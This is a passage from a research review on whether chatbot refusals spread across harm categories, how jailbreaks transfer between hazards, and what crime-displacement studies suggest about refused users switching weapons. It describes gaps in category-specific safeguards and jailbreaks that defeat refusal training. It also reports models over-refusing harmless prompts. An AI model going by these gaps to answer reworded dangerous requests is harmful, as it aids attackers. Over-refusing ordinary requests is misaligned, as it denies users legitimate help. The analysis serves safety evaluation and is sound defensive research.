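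Removing the parameters identified using one harmful category substantially reduced harmful answers in the others. For instance, removing those identified using malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The malware and physical harm sets overlapped considerably, while a set identified using trivia questions shared almost no parameters with the sets from harmful categories. The altered models kept most of their general ability but followed instructions less well.

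This is strong evidence that different harmful answers depend on shared parts of a model, but weaker evidence about refusal training. Orgad and colleagues deleted parameters and measured whether the model could still write a harmful answer with its refusals disabled. They also found that refusing and writing harmful answers depend on largely separate parameters, so removing one ability left the other mostly intact. Refusal might therefore be specific to each category even if the ability to write harmful answers is shared across them.

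Their work suggests that safety training helps create this common structure. In versions of OLMo-3-7B saved at successive stages of training, the parameters for harmful answers became steadily easier to separate from those for ordinary tasks. The clearest change came when developers trained the model to prefer acceptable answers over unacceptable ones. The altered models also refused harmless requests for financial advice more often, a subject close to ones that models learn to refuse.

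### Separating general harm from its category

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, tried to isolate how a model represents a particular category of harm, apart from harm in general. They studied eleven categories in open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each category they built 100 pairs of prompts that differed in intent but little else, such as a plan for growing illegal cannabis and a plan for growing tomatoes. They used the average difference between the harmful and harmless prompts as the direction for that category, and computed a general direction from pairs drawn from all the categories.

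They then subtracted the general part from each category's direction. If v is the category direction and g is the general direction scaled to a length of 1, what remains is:

r = v − (v · g)g

The term (v · g)g is the part of v that lies along g, the general direction. The remainder, r, is perpendicular to g and contains only what is specific to the category.

Park and colleagues added this remainder to the models' processing of harmless instructions and asked the models whether the instruction could cause harm. If the remainder represented only a subject, the answer should have stayed "no". The models often changed their answer for hate and adult content. Child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations had smaller effects, and the other five categories had little or no effect. The ranking of categories was similar in all three models.

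The classification splits weapons between illegal activity and physical harm. Both categories had modest effects, which suggests that these models recognise harmful weapons requests mainly through the general signal, though both also cover other topics.

The remainders could also make a model refuse harmless requests, but less predictably. In Qwen, the remainder for hate raised the share of instructions that the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but led it to refuse only 1.0 percent of them. The remainder for illegal activity raised harm judgements by only 5.1 points, but led the model to refuse 7.1 percent of instructions. Judging an instruction harmful is evidently a separate step from refusing it. Park and colleagues caution that they studied three models of similar size, used one set of harm categories, and identified refusals by searching for fixed phrases.

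*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) also finds both kinds of information in a model's internal state at the end of a prompt. Its method calculates a single refusal score from that state. The paper reports that the same state can be used to distinguish ten categories of harm with a score of 0.937, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### A toy example

As an invented example, suppose a model refuses any request that scores at least 10 points. Its developer trained it to refuse requests for help with explosives but never trained it on incendiary devices. From that training, it learned to give a request up to 12 points for general signs of harm, such as a stated wish to hurt people, and another 5 points if the request is about explosives.

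| Request | General harm | Explosives | Total | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives, with a stated wish to hurt people | 12 | 5 | 17 | Refuses |
| Explosives, dual-use | 6 | 5 | 11 | Refuses |
| Incendiaries, with a stated wish to hurt people | 12 | 0 | 12 | Refuses |
| Incendiaries, dual-use | 6 | 0 | 6 | Answers |
| Harmless question with alarming wording | 6 | 0 | 6 | Answers |

The model refuses the openly harmful request about incendiaries because the general signal is enough to trigger a refusal, even though its training included no such requests. But it answers the dual-use request about incendiaries, although it would refuse a similar one about explosives.

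The developer could close this gap by training the model to add 5 points to every request's score. The dual-use request would then score 11, but so would the harmless question, and the model would refuse both. Something like this may have happened to Qwen3-8B, which refused three-quarters of the safe XSTest prompts.

The example suggests that when users switch categories, the spread of refusals to untrained categories protects most against those who state a violent purpose. Someone who learns from the first refusal to leave out the purpose may get an answer about the next weapon. This is an inference, because most of the experiments on spread used openly harmful requests and have no reported results for dual-use requests in an untrained category.

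Kasliwal and colleagues offer some indirect support. They edited models to refuse requests for unqualified health advice, where harm is often a matter of degree. The edited models refused between 14.2 and 66.4 percent of the requests they were supposed to refuse, while the best result for hate was 92.8 percent. If an edit aimed directly at ambiguous requests has trouble catching them, refusal that spreads from another category will probably catch fewer.

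In real models, a category signal can strengthen the general harm signal, so the two scores don't simply add. When Park and colleagues added a category's remainder at one stage of processing, the general signal usually became stronger at later stages, even though the two had been at right angles at the earlier stage. This effect would tie categories together more closely than the table implies.

### Why a classifier has no reason to spread

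A classifier built for one category lacks the general component. Its developer trains it to distinguish requests about explosives from all other requests, including requests about incendiaries in which the user openly states a violent purpose. Such a request would score 0 in the toy example. Explosives and incendiaries share some vocabulary, so the classifier might flag a few incendiary requests, but its developer would have reason to treat these as errors and train them away.

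The training data encourages this narrowness. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier whose developers generated its training examples from a detailed list of harms, which they note limits what the classifier can cover. They also included harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, to teach the classifier where each category ends. A category's definition can also be narrower than its name suggests. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that the elections category in LlamaGuard-3, a widely used classifier, covers only false information about how elections work, not political manipulation.

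Classifiers that judge whether a request is safe, whatever its subject, behave more like models trained to refuse. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed four randomly chosen topics from one such classifier's training data and then tested it on those topics. The classifier still recognised most of the requests as unsafe. The only notable drop was for copyright violations, where its accuracy fell to 62.2 percent. A classifier trained to detect harm in general can therefore generalise to new topics, but there is no reason to expect this of one trained to detect only requests about biological weapons.

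Even a general classifier may fail to recognize a new kind of harm. *ProGuard* (2025) removed half the categories from several lists of harms and tested whether safety models could tell if unsafe material fit any remaining category. Most of the models struggled. Misuse statistics sorted by category could therefore miss a switch to an unlisted hazard.

### How far small models are a guide

Researchers use small open models because these experiments require retraining a model or altering its parameters, which outsiders can't do with ChatGPT or Claude. The main experiments described here used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the largest commercial systems. They show that refusal can spread between categories and that different harms depend on some of the same parts of the model, but they can't measure how often a commercial chatbot would answer a dual-use question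 about incendiaries.

Commercial training also covers more categories than the experiments did. OpenAI's safety prompts span several categories of harm, according to Yuan and colleagues, and more than half concern illicit activity. A model trained on all of these has probably seen something close to most weapons requests, which would make refusal more likely to spread. The circuit-breakers study is consistent with this, since broad categories protected more than narrow ones. A similar pattern appears when researchers remove refusals. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) found that removing them for a broad "safety" category affected almost every other category, while removing them for cybersecurity had a more limited effect.

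Commercial developers also work hard to reduce over-refusal, which may limit how much refusals spread to other categories. For example, the helpfulness score in GPT-5's training discourages the kind of blanket refusals that political training produced in Qwen3-8B. In the Qwen3-8B study, refusals spread much less in the run that included harmless requests. A commercial model might therefore be good at recognizing harm in general and still answer ambiguous questions about hazards that its training did not single out.

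Model size could also matter. Orgad and colleagues found that larger models separated harmful answers more clearly from ordinary abilities. If that trend continues in still larger models, they might refuse unfamiliar harms while wrongly refusing fewer harmless requests. But the largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and the study examined how models produce harmful answers, not how refusal spreads.

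Outside testers can't tell whether refusal training spreads between categories just by sending prompts to a commercial chatbot. If the chatbot refuses to help with an incendiary device, the refusal may have spread from training on other categories, or the developer may have trained it to refuse incendiary requests specifically. To tell which, testers would need to know what was in the training data, and developers rarely publish that in enough detail.

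## When a safeguard is bypassed for one category, do the others fail too?

In open models, a jailbreak that works for one category often works for others. When testers applied known jailbreaks to eight such models, most of the gap in refusal rates between the most reliably refused hazards and the others disappeared. Open models generally depend on refusal training alone. If a chatbot also has a separate classifier for biological weapons, a jailbreak that defeats its refusal training might get help with incendiaries but still be blocked by the classifier when the request is about biological weapons.

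### Universal and single-request jailbreaks

A single-request jailbreak gets a model to answer one particular question, so the user has to find another jailbreak for the next question. A universal jailbreak, as Anthropic uses the term, gets detailed and accurate answers to most questions within one domain, such as chemical weapons. The same jailbreak may fail on every question about hacking. Its effect on category switching depends on whether it also works outside its domain.

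Developers focus on universal jailbreaks because these make long projects practical. An amateur seeking dozens of answers would need a new single-request jailbreak for each one, but any amateur who found a universal jailbreak on a public forum could use it for all of them. Anthropic says universal jailbreaks were widely available and easy to use when it first committed to the ASL-3 standard, and that it set out to change this.

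Even a universal jailbreak takes work to apply. In Anthropic's public challenge on chemical weapons, participants who had already answered seven of the eight questions still needed at least three hours for the last. On seven of the eight questions, the passing answers also contained fewer of the expected details, on average, than answers from a helpful-only model. This was partly because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a model guarded by similar classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak that drew out about as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

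### How transfer affects the incentive to switch

Suppose a chatbot refuses to help someone with explosives, and the person then finds a jailbreak. If the jailbreak works equally well on every hazard, the person can go back to asking about explosives and has no need to switch to incendiaries. If it works on incendiaries but not on explosives, switching is easier. The incentive to switch therefore depends on how much harder the safeguards are to bypass in one category than in another. Refusal rates for plain requests may not predict that difference well.

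When a jailbreak that works for one category also works for the others, users have less reason to switch categories, because the safeguards have failed in all of them. A lack of category switching in a developer's records therefore doesn't show that its safeguards are working.

Whether a jailbreak for one category will also work on others should depend on which safeguard it defeats. Different kinds of harm share signals inside a model, so a jailbreak that hides the general signs of harm would probably work on many categories, but it may not get past a classifier.

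### Jailbreaks reduce the differences between hazards

The best evidence on transfer comes from MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI systems. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards. The models received each request in its plain form and in versions altered by known jailbreak techniques. An automated judge decided whether each answer was unsafe. The table shows some of the hazards.

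| Hazard | Unsafe answers, plain requests | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |
| All eleven hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% |

With plain requests, the rates for the best and worst guarded hazards were almost 19 percentage points apart. With jailbreaks, the gap shrank to about eight points, and the rate for indiscriminate weapons was close to the average. Maple and colleagues suggest that models no longer detect harm in the altered requests, so refusals fall most for the hazards that models usually refuse most often. On these figures, a user with a working jailbreak would find weapons barely harder than other subjects and would gain little by switching to one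 of them.

The figures are rough, however. The plain rate for indiscriminate weapons works out to seven unsafe answers out of 192. The judge was also unreliable. On answers that people had also labelled, it flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones as unsafe and missed 16.4 percent of the unsafe ones. It can't have raised false alarms that often throughout the benchmark, or more than a third of all answers would have counted as unsafe. But errors of this kind shrink the measured differences between hazards. At those error rates, a true gap of ten points would show up as less than five. Maple and colleagues say that answers to jailbroken requests are harder to judge, so some of the narrowing may come from the judge rather than the models.

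Jailbreaks raised unsafe answers by about 21 points on average in the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbroken requests than to plain ones. Those three may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused whatever they contained, or they may have failed to understand the altered requests. If they recognised the jailbreaks, this defence would protect every category, including hazards that the developers never singled out.

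### Failure rates by category

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested whether models still refuse harmful requests after translation. They turned 200 requests from HarmBench into about 174,000 translated and reworded versions in 60 languages, then measured how often seven open models gave unsafe answers. The results show in which categories refusals fail when a request changes form, although most of the prompts were not jailbreaks in the usual sense. The third column of the table is a simple average of the seven models' rates.

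| HarmBench category | Original requests | Average of seven models | Gemma-4-31B | Apertus-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 34 | 10.6% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Cybercrime | 40 | 9.7% | 6.1% | 24.9% |
| Chemical and biological | 28 | 6.7% | 1.3% | 18.2% |
| Illegal activities | 58 | 4.7% | 2.3% | 9.1% |
| General harm | 21 | 3.9% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Harassment and bullying | 19 | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.3% |

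Safeguards failed most often, on average, on misinformation and cybercrime requests. Chemical and biological requests came third, so these models did not guard the most dangerous subjects best. The pattern varied between models. Gemma-4-31B rarely failed on chemical and biological requests, while Apertus-70B failed on them more often than on most other subjects.

Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B had almost no gap between categories, giving unsafe answers to at most 1 percent of the prompts in each. GPT-OSS-20B also refused about a third of the harmless prompts that the researchers had written to match the harmful ones, but Qwen3.5-27B refused only 3.5 percent. At least on this test, a model can evidently give few unsafe answers in any category without refusing everything that sounds alarming.

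The researchers also tested transfer on a small scale by filling each of their sentence templates with several different sets of details. With Gemma-4-31B, 11.6 percent of the templates led to an unsafe answer for some sets but not others, and only 0.3 percent did so for every set. Most of these failures were closer to single-request jailbreaks than to universal ones, since a wording that worked on one request often failed on a nearly identical one.

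### Why small categories are unreliable

A category tested with only a few requests can look secure by luck, or weak because of one unusual request. A model that would fail on 45 percent of similar requests has about a one in twenty chance of refusing all five in a test, which gives a measured failure rate of zero. With 28 requests, a model that would fail on about 10 percent has the same chance of refusing them all.

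When Neuwinger and colleagues sorted the HarmBench requests into finer groups, Gemma-4-31B had its highest failure rate, 27.8 percent, on intellectual property. That group contained only one request, and the terrorism group contained five. The researchers warn that rates for such groups are based on very few original requests. Translating each request hundreds of times doesn't solve this problem, because all the versions ask for much the same thing.

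A repeat of the test with 500 requests from another collection, WildGuardMix, changed some of the results sharply. Olmo-3.1-32B failed on 6.5 percent of the prompts about violent crime in the first test and 21.2 percent in the second. Chance may not explain all of these changes, because many WildGuardMix requests are longer and already written to get past a model's refusals. The second collection had only one request about biological or chemical misuse, so it can't confirm the earlier result for that category.

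Testing only a sample of HarmBench provides even less evidence about each category. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) used a random sample of 50 requests, including eight on chemical and biological subjects, seven on cybercrime and three on general harm. With one answer per request, a single changed answer would move the chemical and biological rate by 12.5 percentage points. Neither HarmBench nor the MLCommons benchmark has a separate category for incendiary devices, so a weakness there might not show in the rate for a broader category.

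### How an average hides a gap

Gemma-4-31B gave unsafe answers to 4.2 percent of the translated HarmBench prompts overall. That average comes from multiplying each category's failure rate by its number of requests, adding the results and dividing by 200:

(34 × 11.6 + 40 × 6.1 + 28 × 1.3 + 58 × 2.3 + 21 × 1.3 + 19 × 0.7) ÷ 200 = 4.2

The model failed 4.2 percent of the time overall, or about one time in 24, but the rate varied widely by subject. It failed about one time in 77 on chemical and biological prompts and one time in nine on misinformation. The average also depends on which requests the test includes. Without the misinformation requests, it would fall to 2.7 percent, although the model would be no safer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that researchers explain how they averaged their results, because weighting every request equally can produce a different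 figure from weighting every category equally. For Gemma-4-31B, weighting the categories equally gives 3.9 percent.

A failure also doesn't mean quite the same thing in each category. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that help with a harmful activity may have to be correct and usable before the attack counts as a success, whereas an abusive message is harmful as soon as the model writes it. A false news story is probably closer to the abusive message, so some of the gap between misinformation and chemistry may reflect how easy each kind of harm is to produce. Gemma-4-31B also generated the translated prompts, which could have affected its own scores.

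A person who wants to injure people would probably switch to another means of violence rather than to misinformation, and Gemma-4-31B was not clearly weaker on prompts about violence. It failed on 0.4 percent of prompts about terrorism and 0.3 percent of those about violent crime, but 3.8 percent of those about physical harm. All three groups of prompts were small.

### When one category holds and another fails

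*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) contains a clearer case of uneven protection. It compares versions of Mistral-Large on 300 HarmBench requests. The version labelled "Helpful" complied with 15 of the 56 chemical and biological requests and 29 of the 67 cybercrime requests. The version labelled "SA" complied with only two of the chemical and biological requests but still complied with 24 of the cybercrime requests, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Its average compliance rate across all categories was 20.7 percent, compared with about 4 percent for chemical and biological requests and 36 percent for cybercrime.

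A third version, labelled "VA", also complied with two chemical and biological requests, but with only nine of the cybercrime requests. Anyone who tested only the most dangerous subjects would have judged the SA and VA versions equally safe, even though they responded very differently to requests for help with hacking.

The largest gaps between categories might appear in commercial chatbots with classifiers. To measure such a gap, testers would need to try the same jailbreak on the same chatbot in a category that a classifier screens and in one that it doesn't. Anthropic's public challenge covered only chemical weapons, and GAO's tests of four chatbots had no biological scenario, so neither provides this comparison.

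Strict screening can fail. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* describes a universal jailbreak that government researchers found while testing Claude. Anthropic considered the jailbreak so serious that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching them. The article doesn't break the results down by category, so it is unclear whether the jailbreak worked equally well on hazards that the classifiers did not screen.

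A jailbreak that works on every hazard may soon stop working on some of them. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days of discovering a weakness, though a more fundamental flaw might take weeks or months to fix. If a bounty limited to CBRN jailbreaks leads Anthropic to find and repair CBRN failures faster, a jailbreak could stop working on biological weapons while it still worked on incendiaries. Misusers would then have the strongest incentive to switch to incendiaries after the repair, unless Anthropic also improved the model's general refusal training.

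## What happened when other routes to harm were closed?

Criminologists have tested for decades whether people who find one route to crime closed take another. Most tests found no sign of this. The results are less encouraging for changes of offence or method, the closest counterparts to switching from one kind of dangerous request to another. In the best-known study of terrorism, hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors, but kidnappings and assassinations rose.

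### Displacement in a quarter of tests

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes crimes harder or riskier to commit, for example with better locks, without trying to change offenders' motives. Of these evaluations, 102 had checked for displacement or its opposite, diffusion of benefits. Many had checked more than once, for several forms of displacement or with several comparisons. Guerette and Bowers counted each check separately and found signs of displacement in 26 percent and of diffusion in 27 percent.

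The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the figures for each form.

| What changed | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactic | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All forms | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

The even balance in the bottom row depends on checks of nearby areas, which make up almost half of all checks and account for 100 of the 152 findings of diffusion. Without them, displacement outnumbers diffusion by 84 to 52.

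A chatbot user who switches hazards changes either offence or tactic. Checks for these two forms together found displacement 25 percent of the time and diffusion 15 percent of the time. Displacement was about as common as in the review as a whole, but diffusion, the compensating benefit, was much less common. The tactical figures rest on only 49 checks. Even if those checks were all independent, chance alone would leave the true rate of tactical displacement uncertain, between about 13 and 36 percent.

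Two reviewers independently read each check and recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*. This standard is easy to meet, since a coincidental rise in another crime could be enough. The checks can also miss real displacement, because an offender who takes up internet fraud, or moves to a town whose records the researchers can't obtain, doesn't appear in the figures.

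The Center cautions that many of the evaluations were too weakly designed to support confident conclusions, and that a few gave no data for their findings on displacement. Guerette and Bowers thought the studies of tactical displacement in general were too poorly designed to give a reliable rate.

The 26 percent is also a share of checks, not of offenders. A check counts once however many burglars changed their methods, so nobody can use the figure to predict what share of refused chatbot users would ask about another weapon.

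For 13 of the evaluations, Guerette and Bowers could compare the amount of crime that moved to nearby places with the amount that the project prevented. On average, this displacement cancelled only part of the gain. They had no similar comparison for offenders who switched to a different offence or tactic. That comparison would be harder to make because different crimes, such as burglary and pickpocketing, do different amounts of harm.

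### What a change of offence or tactic looks like

One of the few careful tests of tactical displacement involved a scheme that blocked access to the backs of houses. Burglars began to enter through the front more often, but not immediately, so an evaluation that stopped after a few weeks would have missed the change. Crime in the area still fell substantially, because evidently too few offenders had changed their method to cancel the benefit.

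In other cases, offenders did not appear to switch to different crimes, even though a switch seemed likely. When banks in New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell, and researchers found no sign that robbers had turned to robbing banks or to other kinds of robbery. In Sweden, new identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud, and the crimes that fraudsters might have taken up instead did not increase.

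The Center also describes a case in Newport News, Virginia, where people wrongly claimed that a street-corner marijuana market had moved to another spot after police closed it. The second market was much smaller and sold heroin, and none of the marijuana dealers worked there.

The most favourable evidence on changes of offence comes from the New Deal for Communities, a British programme for improving neighbourhoods. Researchers examined 383 zones around the areas that took part. Between 21 and 25 percent of the zones showed diffusion to other offences, while no more than 5 percent showed displacement to them. The corresponding figures in the review by Guerette and Bowers were 16 and 26 percent. But the programme did more than close off opportunities for crime. Broad improvements to a neighbourhood may also reduce people's reasons to offend, which a chatbot's refusal does not do.

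### Hijackers and metal detectors

Burglars and cheque fraudsters want money, and they can often get it legally. Terrorists may be more determined, and switching from one deadly attack to another does much more harm than switching between property crimes.

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, after a wave of hijackings. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly figures from 1968 to 1988 to examine what happened to hijackings and to other kinds of transnational attack. They used a model called a vector autoregression, which predicts the number of attacks of each type from earlier numbers of every type. They then added a term for each new policy. In simplified form, the model is:

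y(t) = A · y(t − 1) + c · D(t) + e(t)

Here y(t) lists the number of attacks of each type in quarter t, and A describes how the previous quarter's attacks affect this quarter's. D(t) is 0 before the policy and 1 afterwards, and e(t) is the variation the model doesn't explain. c estimates how the policy changed the number of attacks of each type. If c is negative for hijackings and positive for kidnappings, the policy may have led attackers to switch from hijackings to kidnappings.

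Enders and Sandler found that after airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings and assassinations increased. So did barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold people hostage inside it. The drop in diplomatic incidents looks like a diffusion of benefits, the opposite of displacement, so the policy apparently had both effects.

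Something similar happened after the United States strengthened embassy security in 1976. In the long run there were fewer barricade missions but more assassinations. Attackers who could no longer take over a building may have found it easier to kill a diplomat outside it.

But a worldwide count of attacks can't show who switched. Kidnappings might have risen because hijackers took them up, or because groups that had never hijacked an aircraft became more active during the same years. The model accounts for earlier patterns of attack, but not for every political change that followed the introduction of metal detectors.

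Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, addressed this problem by studying only groups that had attacked aviation before airports had metal detectors. They compared trends in the methods, targets and weapons of these groups' attacks before and after the detectors were introduced. They describe a "complex set" of displacement and diffusion effects. This is better evidence that some attackers changed their behaviour, because the same groups appear in both periods. It also counts against the idea that those groups entirely replaced hijacking with other attacks.

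In an earlier dissertation, *Unstoppable?* (2011), Hsu tested whether three counterterrorism measures led terrorists to change their weapons, targets or types of attack, and found that in most cases they did not.

### All attacks combined

For *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (2006), Lum, Kennedy and Sherley searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven evaluations that were even moderately rigorous, five of which dealt with airport security. According to the pooled results on CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention practices, tighter airport security led to about 6.25 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The effect on all attacks combined was not statistically significant.

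The individual results split in the same way. Of the evaluations' 28 findings on airport screening, 12 showed a fall in attacks, all in hijackings, and 13 showed a rise, all in other attacks.

The evidence doesn't establish that terrorists replaced each hijacking with something else. Four of the five airport studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they mostly analysed the same attacks. The five studies' agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. A result that is not statistically significant also doesn't rule out a real fall or rise in attacks, because the data may have been too variable to reveal it.

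The pooled figures count events, so an assassination and the hijacking of a full airliner each count as one, although the hijacking endangers many more people. If terrorists switched from hijackings to assassinations, the total number of attacks might stay the same while the number of people at risk fell. Developers who measure misuse by the number of harmful requests would have the same problem.

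Lum and colleagues also collected 28 findings on measures to protect embassies and diplomats. Nineteen showed no clear effect, three showed a fall in attacks and six a rise. Metal detectors were much better at preventing the attacks they were meant to stop, possibly because an airport is easier to control than the streets around an embassy.

### Attacks since September 2001

*A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) found no evidence that tighter security within the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001 pushed terrorists toward American targets abroad. The security measures appeared to have a large influence on attacks against American targets both inside and outside the country.

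*A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (2020), by the same researchers, reported that the share of attacks that killed someone rose from 23 percent before October 2001 to about 64 percent afterwards. Without Iraq and Afghanistan, where the United States was at war, the increase was 18 percentage points instead of 41. The share could rise without any increase in deadly attacks if terrorists carried out fewer attacks that killed no one. Still, a study that only counted attacks would have missed the change.

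Tighter security does not always have this effect. The University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* describes a study by Hsu and McDowall of attacks on aviation and American diplomatic targets between 1970 and 2001. They examined whether terrorists responded to better protection with more forceful attacks on the same targets, and found that the attacks did not become deadlier.

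Some evidence also comes from movements that use both violent and nonviolent methods. *Incorporating Ideas of Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, a thesis on animal-rights and environmental extremism, examined whether government action against these movements' terrorism affected their other activities. It found no displacement and some diffusion of benefits.

These studies cover only a small part of counterterrorism. *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism* (2023) maps 70 studies of what police, courts and prisons do to prevent terrorism. Only one measured displacement or diffusion. Most claims about how terrorists adapt are therefore based on a few historical cases, especially the metal detectors.

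### Restrictions on ingredients for explosives

Controls on the chemicals used in homemade explosives are the closest parallel to a chatbot refusing to help with a bomb. In *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined these controls and considered how bombers might respond if they could no longer buy a particular ingredient.

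In Northern Ireland, the committee's clearest historical example, the authorities restricted individual chemicals, but the Provisional IRA changed its tactics and caused as much damage as before. The committee concluded that controlling one chemical could not adequately reduce the threat, and recommended controlling several together. It sorted 28 chemicals into three priority groups but warned that those in the lower groups could become more important at any time.

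The IRA was still making bombs. A chatbot user who made an equivalent change would be asking for the same kind of weapon by another route, which a developer would not regard as category switching. A safeguard that covers all requests about explosives should cover the new route too. But users could adapt in the same way to safeguards built around particular routes, such as Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers.

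Bombers can also use explosive materials that need no restricted ingredients. In the United States, a large majority of explosives incidents already involved commercial explosives or other manufactured products, perhaps because people could buy them legally. The committee therefore said that controls on ingredients alone could not eliminate bombings. This is evidence of a gap in the controls but not of displacement, because many of the bombers may have chosen those products from the start.

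The committee also recognised "the potential for displacement beyond the realm of explosive materials". Terrorists who could not make bombs might turn to knives, firearms or vehicles, all of which had been used in recent attacks in the United States and Europe. Its examples do not include incendiary devices.

The committee did not measure this kind of displacement. Its examples show that terrorists had other ways to kill people, but not that they had wanted explosives and failed to get them. Someone who drives a car into a crowd may never have considered a bomb. To find out whether the controls affected attackers' choice of weapon, researchers would have to compare attacks before and after a restriction, ideally in countries that introduced it at different times.

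Some European Union members have banned sales to the public of certain chemicals that can be used to make bombs, while others require a licence or keep a register of buyers. According to the National Academies, preliminary evidence suggested that these rules had reduced the amount of the chemicals on the market and helped the authorities investigate suspicious incidents. Neither finding shows what would-be bombers did when they couldn't get the chemicals.

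### Domestic gas in Britain

Britain's household gas became much less poisonous during the 1960s and 1970s. In England and Wales, suicides involving the gas fell almost to zero, and the overall suicide rate fell by about 30 percent. This is some of the strongest evidence that people do not always find a substitute, because the overall rate would not have changed if everyone had turned to another method.

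Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, took this as evidence that opportunity can affect whether a person acts at all, as well as when, where and how. They reasoned that if even suicide depends partly on opportunity, crime probably does too.

Some substitution may have occurred. Kreitman (1976), in *The Coal Gas Story*, examined suicide rates from 1960 to 1971 and found that deaths involving gas fell in every age group and both sexes as the gas became less poisonous. But suicides by other means generally rose, markedly in some groups. Total suicides still fell, so any substitution was incomplete.

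The overall decline in suicides seemed smaller in Scotland and the Netherlands. In a follow-up study, *Crime as Opportunity*, Clarke and Mayhew concluded that an unrelated rise in other suicides had hidden the effect of the safer gas. This is hard to prove, because an unrelated rise and a switch to other methods can look the same in national statistics. The researchers could at least compare countries that changed gas at different times, which makes it less likely that one coincidence explains everything.

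Suicide is a poor guide to planned violence against others in at least one respect. A suicidal crisis may pass while a method is out of reach, and the person may never return to the idea, but someone who has planned an attack for months has more time to look for an alternative. Still, the gas figures show that people with a strong wish to act don't always find another way.

### What makes people switch

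Whether offenders look for a substitute seems to depend on how much they want to offend, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and how close those alternatives are. These factors help explain why hijackers appeared to substitute more than people did after Britain's gas supply changed.

People with a persistent need are the most likely to switch. For example, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says that offenders with a drug addiction tend to move to whatever crime will support it. People who act on emotion are less likely to continue once their situation changes. By this reasoning, someone who asks a chatbot about weapons while angry should be easier to stop than someone committed to a political cause, even if they type the same question.

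Even regular offenders may give up. When researchers in Britain interviewed burglars in the 1980s, only 43 percent said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented a burglary. Some took the failure as a sign of bad luck and gave up crime for the day. In London, many women left street prostitution altogether after police made it harder to work in one area. Researchers found that the women had not been committed to the trade and had worked there because it was an easy way to make money.

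Familiarity matters because a new crime may require skills that an offender doesn't have. Even a determined offender needs time to learn them, so a safeguard may reduce crime for a while before displacement begins. Terrorist groups often have members with different skills, and some already know how to carry out several types of attack. The IRA could change its bombs because it had people who knew how to make them. A person acting alone usually has fewer options.

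An alternative also has to be worth the effort. A shoplifter who steals the odd item from a local supermarket probably won't travel across town to steal from another one after the local one improves its security.

Researchers have rarely tested these predictors directly. Most evaluations record how many crimes occurred, but not how badly the offenders wanted to commit them or what else they knew how to do. The predictors fit the cases above, but people who already know how a case turned out can easily find a motive that seems to explain it.

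### Where the comparison with a chatbot fails

The switches between crimes that criminologists study take effort. A hijacker who turns to kidnapping has to choose a victim, plan the attack and find somewhere to hold a hostage. That effort discourages many offenders from switching, but a chatbot user who is refused can ask about another weapon in one sentence. At this stage, users may therefore switch topics far more often than offenders switch crimes.

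Acting on a chatbot's answer is harder than asking for it. Someone who has learned about incendiaries still needs to obtain materials and carry out the attack without being caught. Of a hundred refused users, thirty might ask about a second weapon and only one try to use it. Most of the crime studies measured offences, which correspond to that one user, while a developer's records would show the thirty who asked. The 26 percent from the burglary and fraud evaluations therefore doesn't estimate either number.

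A chatbot also makes it easier to find out what a safeguard covers. A burglar has to approach houses and risk arrest to learn which ones have new locks, while a chatbot user can send a request and see within seconds whether it is refused. Diffusion of benefits depends partly on uncertainty about what a safeguard covers, and chatbot users have less of that uncertainty, although they still can't tell whether the company has flagged their account.

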